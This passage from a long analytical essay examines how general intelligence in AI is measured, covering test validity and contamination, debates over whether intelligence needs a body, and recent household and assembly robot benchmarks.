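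Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether a model matches the median human, because it describes how models compare with each other, not with people. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so there was no variation for any other score to predict. In the same comparison, GPT-5 reached full marks in mathematics. A psychologist who met a person with full marks in mathematics would expect her to remember yesterday's conversation and would nearly always be right, but the same inference about GPT-5 would have been wrong.

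### When the same test measures something else

Two candidates can also get the same score on a test for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for models, including Raven's puzzles, and tried them on small groups of people. In one, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box without reason. The main difficulty for people is remembering where they have looked. They scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. Models always had the record, since they would otherwise have started afresh on every turn. Even so, several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text describing the same boxes.

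So a test that measures memory in people mostly measured how well models could read a picture and keep track of what it showed. The format of Raven's puzzles also affected people and models differently. People averaged 81% on the picture version and only 43 to 44% on a version written in symbols, whereas models generally did better with text. This matters for *A Definition of AGI*, which converts results on both versions into human percentiles. If people find the written version harder, testers need separate human results for it, because comparing a model's score on the written version with people's scores on the picture version would hold the model to too high a standard.

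In the third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to measure adaptation, on which GPT-5 scored zero, but Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did best on this test, with more of them in the human range than on the other two. The studies used different versions and scoring rules, so they don't contradict each other, but taken alone, they suggest very different answers about whether models can adapt. The samples of nine to eleven people make exact comparisons unreliable, though the difference between 81% and 44% is probably too large to be due to chance.

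Psychologists have long had ways to check whether a test measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies several of them to AI. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of different ones. It has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability it is meant to measure.

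*A Definition of AGI* is strongest on content validity, because few AI tests cover anything like its range. Its weakest point is prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score isn't a direct predictor of automation, and they don't report whether systems with higher totals also do better on tasks outside the battery. Decades of studies link general ability in people to school results and job performance, but similar work on machines has barely started.

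Few AI benchmarks do much better. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 38% reused human exams or other existing material. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers judging the same paper didn't always agree.

### Test questions in the training data

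Reusing a human exam also risks contamination, which means that the questions may already be in the model's training data. A pupil who memorises the answers to last year's arithmetic paper will struggle when the numbers change, and her teacher will notice. A model's training data can include thousands of past papers, with worked solutions and online discussions, and its developers may not know which papers it includes.

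Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. When other researchers gave models a new set of similar questions, scores dropped significantly, probably because some of the original questions had been in the training data. GSM8K is also part of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI battery, in which a score above 95% earns full marks in arithmetic if the model passes checks for memorisation.

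The AGI score therefore depends heavily on those checks. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones, and they keep their Raven's puzzles private. However, they don't say how far a score may fall after rephrasing before a model loses its points, so one grader might accept a drop from 97% to 90% that another might take as proof of memorisation.

A model can also do well on new questions without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do the same calculations with awkward numbers. The answer format also affects scores. On the written Raven's puzzles, Haznitrama and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% when it could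 choose from eight options but 39% when it had to produce the answer itself, while GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 61%. Which model seems better at fluid reasoning therefore depends on the answer format, which has little to do with reasoning.

*A Definition of AGI* partly guards against leaked tests. It specifies tasks and usually treats datasets as necessary but not sufficient evidence, so a grader can switch to a better test when an old one leaks. But two graders can then use different tests and arrive at different totals. In several places, the paper also accepts a single exam or dataset as sufficient, subject to the same loosely defined checks.

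### The case for a stated battery

These faults would be enough to reject the score if there were a well-validated measure of general intelligence in machines, but none exists. The usual alternative is a person's impression after a few weeks of using a model. Contamination and shortcuts can distort impressions too, and impressions give too much weight to whatever the person uses the model for. A programmer who starts a new session for each task might never notice that the model can't form lasting memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues noticed because memory was on their list of abilities to test.

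People who disagree with a stated battery can also correct it. Fourati could recalculate the totals under different rules because the domain scores were public, and readers can recalculate his totals with a different floor. Nobody can do this with Thompson's percentage, which has no formula. Aguilera Briones credits the battery with taking its domains from an established theory, which kept its authors from inventing a list to suit a verdict. He adds that they still chose the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores. The domains are a little less fixed than he suggests, because McGrew helped write both the theory and the paper, and because splitting one memory ability into two can change a total so much.

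The argument for a stated battery of tests is stronger for the ten separate scores than for the single total. Anyone can check the claim that GPT-5 failed every test of storing new memories by repeating the tests. The claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI also depends on equal weights, an arithmetic mean and the assumption that human tests work the same way on machines. Researchers could test that last assumption by scoring a range of models on the battery, giving them everyday tasks that it doesn't include, and checking whether the totals predict which models succeed.

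## Whether general intelligence requires a body

Hendrycks and colleagues left motor skills out of their battery because they wanted to test a machine's cognitive abilities, not its physical ones. Thompson insists on a body. One of his readers objected that paralysis didn't lessen the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence, and that putting a language model into a robot wouldn't make it any smarter. Chen and colleagues use the same example in their *Nature* commentary. According to Johnson, they point out that Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and they conclude that intelligence doesn't depend on motor abilities.

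Thompson gives three replies in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. He quotes a definition of intelligence that includes dealing with "new or trying situations", and asks whether anyone could deal with a new physical situation without a body. He notes that Hawking had more than two decades of full movement and sensation before his disease weakened him. He also says that all major IQ tests for children include handling objects such as blocks and toys.

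Each reply supports a different claim about bodies. The question about new situations concerns what intelligence is, Hawking's healthy youth concerns how people acquire it, and the IQ tests concern how to detect it. Much human work is physical, which is a fourth reason to require a body but is not in Thompson's replies. A person can consistently accept any one of these four claims and reject the rest.

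### A body as part of intelligence

One argument that intelligence requires a body starts from the premise that intelligence is the ability to cope with one's surroundings. Coping consists of perceiving and acting, and only something with a body can do either. By this argument, a machine without a body isn't intelligent, however well it answers questions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the best-known case for building AI this way. Most AI researchers of the 1980s designed systems in which one part turned sensor readings into a description of the world, a central part reasoned about that description to make a plan, and another part carried out the plan. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) proposed removing the central part. Brooks built robots from independent parts that each connected perception directly to action. One part might stop the robot from hitting things, while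 another made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot didn't need a detailed description of the room because it could keep sensing the room.

Brooks reported that his robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices, and he concluded that the distinction between central and peripheral systems disappears. *Intelligence Without Reason*, also from 1991, introduces the two cornerstones of his approach, embodiment and situatedness. Situatedness means responding to the surroundings themselves rather than to a description of them. If all intelligence worked this way, a system without a body could not be intelligent.

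The best objection to requiring a body is that some intelligent activity isn't a response to anything physically present. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed that a creature can do a startling amount without reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what it can do without concepts. A robot can avoid a chair by sensing it, but it can't work out whether next year's budget will balance just by sensing its surroundings. According to the review *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks later explained that he did allow robots to have partial models of the world. That makes his position more plausible but weakens the argument for a body, because a machine that can reason with an internal model can do some of its thinking without moving.

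Hawking is a counterexample of the same kind. Will Conner replies that Hawking was never disembodied, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where philosophers discussed the *Nature* commentary. Conner thinks people require embodiment because intelligence involves receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, which Hawking did throughout his life with the help of technology. This seems right about Hawking, but feedback doesn't have to be physical. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the mistake also adapts to feedback. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, made a similar point against Brooks, arguing that operating systems and databases are real environments where researchers can study complete agents more cheaply than with robots.

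Thompson asks about new physical situations, which an emergency call handler deals with all day without touching anything. If instructing someone else counts as dealing with a situation, Hawking could do it, and so can a language model with a telephone line. If it doesn't count, Hawking became less intelligent as his muscles failed, which Thompson's reader denied and few people would accept.

In their commentary, Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because the definition already uses humans as the standard. If controlling a body is one of the core human cognitive abilities, a disembodied alien could be intelligent without having AGI in their sense. His objection rebuts the charge of bias. It shows that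 a definition based on human tasks must specify whether they include movement, but not that intelligence needs a body.

### Learning through a body

A person could accept that Hawking stayed intelligent without moving and still doubt that he could have become intelligent that way. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes a similar argument about language. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols, so she never learns what any of them mean. She needs to know what some of the symbols refer to without looking them up.

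The meanings of words can't all come from other words, so some must come from direct contact with things. Harnad (1991) calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. In his view, the contact comes from sensing objects and acting on them, so a machine that really uses language as people do would probably need robotic abilities, even if a written test never directly required them.

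Language models are the obvious objection to requiring a body. Harnad wrote in 1991 that it was hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" from hearsay alone. Models trained on text now do much of this. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Harnad's test would last a lifetime, so a short conversation doesn't refute him, but it makes his prediction look less secure.

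Harnad has since answered the objection. In a 2026 exchange with two chatbots, *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, he says that language models cheat by using "crib notes" from the writing of countless people whose own words are grounded. This is a plausible account of how a model can describe a lemon without having tasted one. But if other people's written experience can give a machine the ability to perform a task, the machine doesn't need a body of its own to acquire that ability. Harnad can still deny that the machine understands what it writes, but most operational definitions of AGI are based only on what a machine can do.

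Research on child development supports a version of the argument that doesn't depend on language alone. In *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, which Thompson recommends, Kremelberg (2019) reviews findings that children need bodily experience to develop advanced thought, and generalises from them to AGI. But evidence about how children learn can't rule out another route for machines. Morris and colleagues are more cautious and allow that a body may be necessary for learning what some cognitive tasks require, or may be one of several ways to learn it.

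People with lifelong motor impairments are a better test case than Hawking, who could run and hold a pen as a boy. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never crawl or walk, yet their intelligence is typically normal. So Thompson is right that Hawking had a healthy youth, but wrong if he means that Hawking's intelligence depended on it.

These children still see, hear and feel, and most can move a little. Parents bring them objects and show them what happens when a cup falls. Their development is strong evidence that ordinary movement isn't necessary, but it leaves open whether senses are. Harnad similarly agrees that blind people have minds but doubts that anyone could lose every sense and still have a mind. In *Vector Grounding?*, he adds that people don't all have to ground the same words directly, and mentions Helen Keller, who lost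 her sight and hearing before she was two and learned language through touch. So if the claim about learning is right at all, a system may need only a camera or a touch sensor, which is much less than the capable robot Thompson has in mind.

### Physical tasks as evidence

Physical tasks could be a good test of intelligence even if intelligence doesn't need a body. In the coffee test, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, with a combination of objects that no training data contains exactly. It has to find what it needs, plan, and recover if the filters are missing, so success is evidence that it can do these things in general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) interprets the test this way, as a reminder that people adapt well to places they have never seen.

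Harnad's Total Turing Test is the strongest version of this idea. Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if people exchanging written messages with it couldn't tell it from a person. Harnad would also require it to do everything people do with objects and with each other, without people being able to tell the difference. He compares a test of only a few abilities to a law of motion that covers only some objects, because far more wrong laws would fit a few cases than would fit every case.

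Another reason Harnad prefers the robotic test is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the symbols. His replies could convince a Chinese speaker, although he understands none of them. A computer that passes the written test by following the same rules therefore needn't understand Chinese either.

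Harnad asks what happens if the machine must also see. Searle's argument requires him to do everything the machine does internally and still lack the ability in question. If Searle is given only the output of the machine's cameras, he has left out part of what the machine does. If he looks at the objects himself, he sees them. Neither case shows that the machine could pass without seeing.

In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) objects that the stricter test conflicts with Harnad's other views. Harnad holds that private experience is the only evidence of consciousness and that no behaviour can prove a machine has a mind. If so, Hauser argues, adding more behaviour to the test can't help. This is a serious problem for a test of consciousness but not for a test of AGI, which is meant to measure the machine's abilities.

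French (2000), in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, argues that the written Turing Test is already too hard. If the judges are rigorous enough, only something with a human body and a human life could pass, so an intelligent machine might fail because it had never been a person. He compares this to measuring strength by whether someone can lift a rock so enormous that even very strong people fail. His argument applies more strongly to the Total Turing Test, and it is a good reason to base an AGI test on whether the machine made the coffee rather than whether it moved like a person.

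Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a co-author of Goldfeder and Wyder's paper, has said for years in talks and interviews that a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice, and that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load the dishwasher without special training. Yet AI systems passed the bar exam before anyone had built a household robot as capable as the child or a car that learned as quickly as the teenager. LeCun concludes that these systems lack a good model of how the physical world behaves, which people acquire by watching and acting.

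The lack of products is now weaker support for this argument, because driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Thompson's log for September 2026 also describes DrivingBench, a test in which language models drove a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of the course on its first attempt and all of it on its second. The comparison of learning speed is still stronger support, since developers trained driverless taxis on far more than twenty hours of driving. Astra learned the course quickly, but it drove slowly, with a supervisor ready to brake, and the course was much simpler than a city street.

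A more general objection is that a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In HomeBody, a project from Stanford and Caltech in which Astra controls a humanoid robot, the robot's finger motors overheat during long periods of work. A robot that drops a mug for that reason may have planned the job perfectly. Physical success is therefore better evidence of intelligence than physical failure is of its absence, provided nobody programmed the robot for that one task.

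In discussing IQ tests, Thompson overlooks how psychologists deal with the same problem when they test children. The full IQ score on the WISC-V, the current American edition of the Wechsler test for school-age children, comes from seven subtests. One uses blocks and one requires a pencil, but a child can do the other five by speaking or pointing. Raven's matrices, which Hendrycks and colleagues use in their battery, require only choosing an answer. In the Columbia Mental Maturity Scale, originally made for children with cerebral palsy, a child looks at several drawings and points to the one that doesn't belong.

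Psychologists use such tests because a child with weak hands may do badly with blocks even if she can see how they should fit together. They worry that including the blocks would make her score too low, whereas if moving blocks were itself part of intelligence, leaving them out would make it too high. Thompson's example establishes only that blocks are useful evidence about children who can handle them.

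### Physical work

The last claim doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. If AGI means a machine that can do what people do, and a large part of what people do is building, nursing, cooking and cleaning, then a machine that can't do physical tasks isn't AGI. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, a 2022 forum post that Thompson also recommends, says that whether AGI needs a body depends on how AGI is defined. It then adopts the definition "as good or better than a human in every aspect", which is also Thompson's short definition. Under that definition, AGI needs a body because "every aspect" includes physical tasks such as carrying a box upstairs.

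The best objection to requiring a body is that usefulness and intelligence are different. A forklift does valuable physical work, but nobody considers it intelligent. Someone who wants "AGI" to describe a mind can leave robots out of the definition and still agree that they will matter enormously. The reply is that many definitions already measure intelligence by useful tasks. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to economically valuable work. Anyone who adopts that standard needs a reason to count an accountant's work but not a plumber's.

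Morris and colleagues give little reason for leaving physical tasks out of their levels of AGI. They observe that most definitions focus on cognitive tasks, by which they mean non-physical ones, and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their non-physical ones. They suggest that physical skill makes a system more general but shouldn't be a requirement. Neither observation supports that conclusion, since a task doesn't stop being part of general ability because machines are bad at it. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls the exclusion "particularly mysterious", because physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than others, and argues that putting the mental above the physical is a choice about values.

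Morris and colleagues could have given a practical reason for not requiring a body. A machine that did all office work, scientific theory and programming would change society greatly even if it couldn't pick up a cup. A government that used the word "AGI" as a warning would want the warning before robots became equally capable.

They also infer that OpenAI's charter doesn't refer to physical work, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. According to Thompson's log, the company was building its own humanoid hardware by September 2026. The inference was reasonable at the time, but the charter's wording does little to settle whether physical work is included, since the same sentence now applies to a company with plans for robots.

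Goldfeder and colleagues criticise cognitive-only definitions more directly, including one by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which AGI can do almost any cognitive task that humans can. They object that this isn't general, partly because it seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. Adding a body wouldn't satisfy them, however, because they also object to using humans as the standard. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player, but he is far worse than programs that aren't especially hard to write.

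Hassabis and Elon Musk replied in 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without limits, while his critics are describing what people can learn in practice.

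Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns. "Any task" would seem to include physical work such as plumbing, but they expect specialised systems to do best, and write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry.

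Their denial that humans are general, like Majumdar's similar point, does little to weaken a median-human definition. Their complaint about locomotion is a stronger objection to definitions that leave out the body, because anyone who measures generality by the range of things people can do has to explain why walking across a room doesn't count.

### Borrowing a robot

A language model can now control a robot that its developers didn't build. HomeBody connects GPT-6 Astra to a humanoid made by Unitree. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra builds a simulated copy of the room. When someone asks for their medicine, Astra recalls the drawer where it saw the medicine and sends the robot to fetch it. Astra runs on a remote server and chooses from a library of ready-made skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer.

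Someone who thinks a body is part of intelligence has reason to reject this arrangement, because a central planner that sends commands to separate motor skills is close to the design Brooks wanted to abolish. Harnad's test concerns performance, so a borrowed robot could pass it by matching people at everything they do. But he expected that sensing and acting would have to be built into a machine's thinking, and doubted that engineers could simply attach them to a system that manipulates symbols. If systems like HomeBody keep improving, he was probably wrong about that.

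Giving a model a robot after training doesn't meet the demand that it learn through a body, but it can help test whether that demand is justified. If the model controls the robot well from the start, it must have learned much of what it needed without a body. Models can also continue learning once they have a robot, though much of the practice may take place in simulation. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon built a virtual copy of a pedal bin and practised balancing a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot on three legs before pressing the real pedal. Ben Goertzel had earlier recommended simulated worlds as a middle course in *Post-Embodied AI*, noting that they offer less to sense and do than the physical world but save researchers from getting stuck on engineering. If simulated practice is enough, a model can meet the demand without a physical robot.

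A borrowed robot works well for testers who want physical tasks as evidence of general intelligence, as long as they know which part of the system did what. Astra remembered the right drawer, but the grip on the handle was partly the work of the people who wrote the skill library. Testing the model on different machines strengthens the evidence, because a model that can control an unfamiliar arm, a humanoid and a car is less likely to depend on preparation for one of them. *Physical AI* (2026) requires this of what it calls physical AGI, which must work across tasks, environments and bodies, and learn what it doesn't know without being redesigned for each task.

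If a body is required because physical work matters, it makes no difference who owns the robot. An employer who rents a robot from one company and a model from another cares whether they can do the job reliably and at what price. Thompson's standard is even more permissive. In September 2026 he wrote that "no single platform is required" and that demonstrations on different systems would be enough, so one robot could make the beds while another assembled the furniture. That would be reasonable for a workforce, but two robots that can each do only one of these jobs are not one machine at the level of a median human.

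## Physical tests and what robots have achieved

Proposed tests of a machine's general physical ability usually involve one of two household tasks, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen (Wozniak's coffee test) or assembling flat-pack furniture from its printed instructions. Making coffee takes few precise movements, but the machine has to find the filters and other supplies. Assembling furniture requires more precision, even with all the parts and a plan provided, because a crooked screw in an early step can make a later step impossible. Both are tasks most adults can probably do, which makes them reasonable samples of what a median human can do with a body.

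### Rules the tests need

The coffee test requires an unfamiliar kitchen but doesn't specify whether the robot may survey it before starting. HomeBody's robot explored its kitchen first, and according to *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, the survey included an iPhone video and laser scans. A guest would look around the kitchen too, so it seems fair to let the robot do the same if this counts towards its time. An engineer who labels the cupboards on the robot's map, however, has done part of the task.

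People can also help robots remotely. 1X is taking orders for its home robot NEO at $20,000, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated jobs. If an operator makes coffee through the robot's arms, the result is evidence of the operator's ability rather than the robot's.

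Neither household test has a rule about damage, so a robot could also fill one cup, break two others and still pass. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine language models control a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile.

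Neither test sets a time limit, limits the number of attempts, or specifies an observer. A robot that needs two hours and six tries could pass, and a company that films its own robot can publish only the sixth try. Editing can also hide how fast the robot works. *Where autonomy works*, Epoch AI's March 2026 review of robot capabilities, reports that it was hard to judge how fast one robot put earphones into their case because the video's speed varied.

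A robot can also pass the furniture test, as it is usually summarized, with a program written for a single piece of furniture. In 2018, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two industrial robot arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. The arms located the parts with a 3D camera and used force sensors to find the holes. But the researchers had worked out the order of the steps themselves and programmed it for that chair, so the arms could not have started on a table without a new program.

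*FurnitureBench* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) makes it easier for laboratories to compare their robots on the same assembly tasks. It provides designs for eight pieces of model furniture that anyone can 3D-print, a set-up guide, and a large collection of demonstrations for training robots. But everyone can train on the same eight models, so a high score wouldn't show that a robot can build a kit it has never seen.

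Epoch AI's version of the furniture test closes several of these gaps. The robot must autonomously assemble a piece about as complex as IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table, without having trained on that model of furniture. It may take up to four times as long as an average person, and the finished piece must be sound enough for normal use. In March 2026 Epoch AI rated this task "early research stage", its lowest level. The closest demonstration it found was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person put in all the screws. The last plank had special handles to help the robot grip it.

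### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran a household test with unusually explicit rules in September 2026. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he posted about four hours of video of the robot working there (Adcock, 2026). A model called Helix 2.5 controlled the robot.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the rules, which Figure fixed before the trials began. The robot had three chores:

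- In the living room, it had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each toy.
- It had to fold towels so that the four corners lay within about an inch of each other, in at most three minutes per towel.
- On the bed, the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, with the fabric smooth. The limit was a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

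A chore counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished it or a person stepped in for safety. Figure reports that the robot succeeded in 56% of its attempts. Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, puts this at 237 successes in 420 attempts. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

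The table compares Figure's rules with those of the coffee test and Epoch AI's furniture task.

| Condition | Coffee test | Epoch AI's furniture task | Figure's trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Unfamiliar kitchen; mapping not mentioned | No training on the model it builds | No data from the homes; chores learned elsewhere |
| Human help | Not mentioned | None | Any safety intervention is a failure |
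| Attempts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 420 |
| Time | Not mentioned | Up to four times an average person's | Limits for each toy, towel, pillow and side of the duvet |
| Damage | Not mentioned | Result must be sound | No separate rule reported |
| Observer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Figure, with blind evaluation |

If the 420 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. But each home had 14 attempts on average, and a home with a narrow bedroom or a slippery floor probably caused several failures. If attempts in the same home correlate at 0.2, the margin grows to about nine points, and the true rate for homes like these could be from 47% to 65%.

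Figure calls the result zero-shot, meaning that the robot had no training for the particular places and objects, though it had trained on all three chores elsewhere. That is fair for a comparison with a median adult, who has also made beds before. A more important qualification is that Figure adapted its base model into a separate, fixed version for each chore, whereas an adult can go from the towels to the bed without any such change.

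Figure mainly compared Helix 2.5 with an otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Index, the company's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. Helix 2.5 succeeded 56% of the time, and the model without Index succeeded 9% of the time (Леви gives 8.3%). The difference looks enormous partly because of the strict pass rule. If a living room has 14 toys and the robot has the same chance with each, raising its success rate per toy from 84% to 96% would raise its chance of clearing the whole room from 9% to 56%.

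An earlier result from Physical Intelligence makes Figure's explanation for the improvement more plausible. The success of its model π0.5 with familiar kinds of object fell from 83% to 57% when the company left out training data recorded by stationary robots in many other places. Both findings suggest that varied experience elsewhere helps a robot in a new home.

The robot's speed in the trials was less impressive. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) timed one video in which the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. In another, it tidied a room in about a minute and a half and recovered from a failed grasp by trying again from a different angle.

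Thompson wrote that Helix 2.5 "fulfills the Woz AGI test at scale", because a humanoid walked into an unfamiliar home and immediately got to work. None of the three chores was making coffee, and none required the robot to search cupboards, pour hot liquid or operate an appliance. Epoch AI had named unfamiliar appliance controls as an open problem even for laundry and tidying, the household jobs it considered closest to deployment.

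Thompson could reply that the coffee was only an example and that the real test is whether a robot can be useful in a stranger's home. Figure's trials are good evidence that a robot can be, but they also showed a 44% failure rate, and a person who failed at nearly half of such simple jobs would not seem like an average adult.

### Light bulbs, bags and bows

Assembling furniture requires finer hand movements than tidying does. Google DeepMind has published success rates for some of these movements. Its Gemini Robotics 2 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 models, released in July and November 2026, turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into a robot's movements. The table gives the company's own figures, as recorded in Thompson's log.

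| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Insert a part precisely, with a two-fingered gripper | Gemini Robotics 2 | 89.6% |
| Pick up an object from a shelf | Gemini Robotics 2 | 76.3% |
| Pick up an object from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 45.7% |
| Tie a trash bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 40% |
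| Screw in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Pack pastries with tongs | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 62% |
| Fold trousers | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 40% |

The same robot hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post by the software company eesel AI, attributes the gap to the different motions. Unscrewing tolerates a loose, slightly crooked grip, but to screw a bulb in, the robot has to keep it aligned with the socket while turning it. In a caption quoted in the post, Google DeepMind concedes that handling objects with several fingers "remains challenging".

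Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the delicate actions its robots can complete. That is true of a robot that succeeds about one time in three, so a reader of the page could miss how often the robots fail. Press reports were more informative. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* gave the 40% and 44% rates for the bags and described the robots as still slow.

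These rates can also go out of date within months. In the company's tests, Gemini Robotics 2 never closed the toolbox lid, untied the bow or hung the cardigan, and it packed the pastries only 5% of the time. The higher rates for version 2.5 suggest that a low rate may not be a lasting limit. They don't show whether the robot could pass the furniture test, though, because Google DeepMind showed no assembly with several fasteners, according to Thompson's entry for the new model.

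Robots do better in workplaces that suit them. Thompson's log records a 96% success rate for a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 that gathered sets of parts at Mercedes-Benz plants. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks varied products from storage pods at close to human speed, according to Epoch AI. A factory or warehouse can keep its shelves and lighting the same every day, so success there is weaker evidence that a robot could work in a stranger's kitchen.

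Practice also changes the result. In August 2026 the company Generalist AI reported that its model GEN-1.5 averaged a 59% success rate across ten tasks after a single demonstration of each. The average rose to 83% with five minutes of data per task and brief further training. Testers therefore have to specify how much practice a robot may have before its score counts, as they would for a person who has never used an espresso machine.

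### Understanding a build and doing it

A machine could fail the furniture test because it doesn't understand the instructions or because it can't carry them out. Epoch AI tested models' understanding of instructions in September 2026 with its Furniture Assembly Benchmark. Its staff assembled three IKEA items with some deliberate mistakes and photographed them at different stages. A model receives a photo, the manual and a tool for enlarging the image, and has to find the steps that went wrong and describe the errors.

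Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 80%. The best model in November 2025 had scored 28%. Epoch AI itself warned that 60 photos of three builds make it hard to tell how far the result applies to other physical tasks. Even if the photos were independent, the margin of error would be about ten points either way.

Epoch AI had first tried a test closer to actual furniture assembly. According to Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η AI να συναρμολογήσει ένα έπιπλο IKEA;*, the researchers asked models for assembly instructions and followed them, often with chaotic results. They then switched to having the models inspect human work. Inspection is useful for an assistant that helps people with repairs, but as Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* notes, the benchmark doesn't test whether a machine can plan and carry out a build from scratch.

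*Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), another test of understanding, does include people. It asks multiple-choice questions about videos of real furniture assembly, such as when two parts were joined or which part is which after they have moved. In *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*, the website of the radio station 101.5 The Fox reports that people scored above 94% and the best AI systems about 41%. The systems included GPT-5, which is much older than Astra, so the low score doesn't contradict Astra's 80%. Following parts through a video may also be harder than checking a photograph against a manual.

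Astra's results with real robots were far less even. Thompson's log includes tests by RoboCurve, which runs AI models on physical robot arms. Astra placed a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts (95%), but succeeded only 10% of the time at inserting a part with about a millimetre of tolerance. Assembling flat-pack furniture requires such precise insertion repeatedly, for dowels and cam locks. With only 20 attempts at the block task, the true success rate there could plausibly be as low as 75%.

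The same split appears in simulation. RoboDojo, a benchmark from several universities, has 42 simulated tasks, and Astra briefly had the highest average. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found in the task-by-task results that Astra did very well when the difficulty was mostly intellectual, as in arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models had the opposite strengths, and one of them might have come first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

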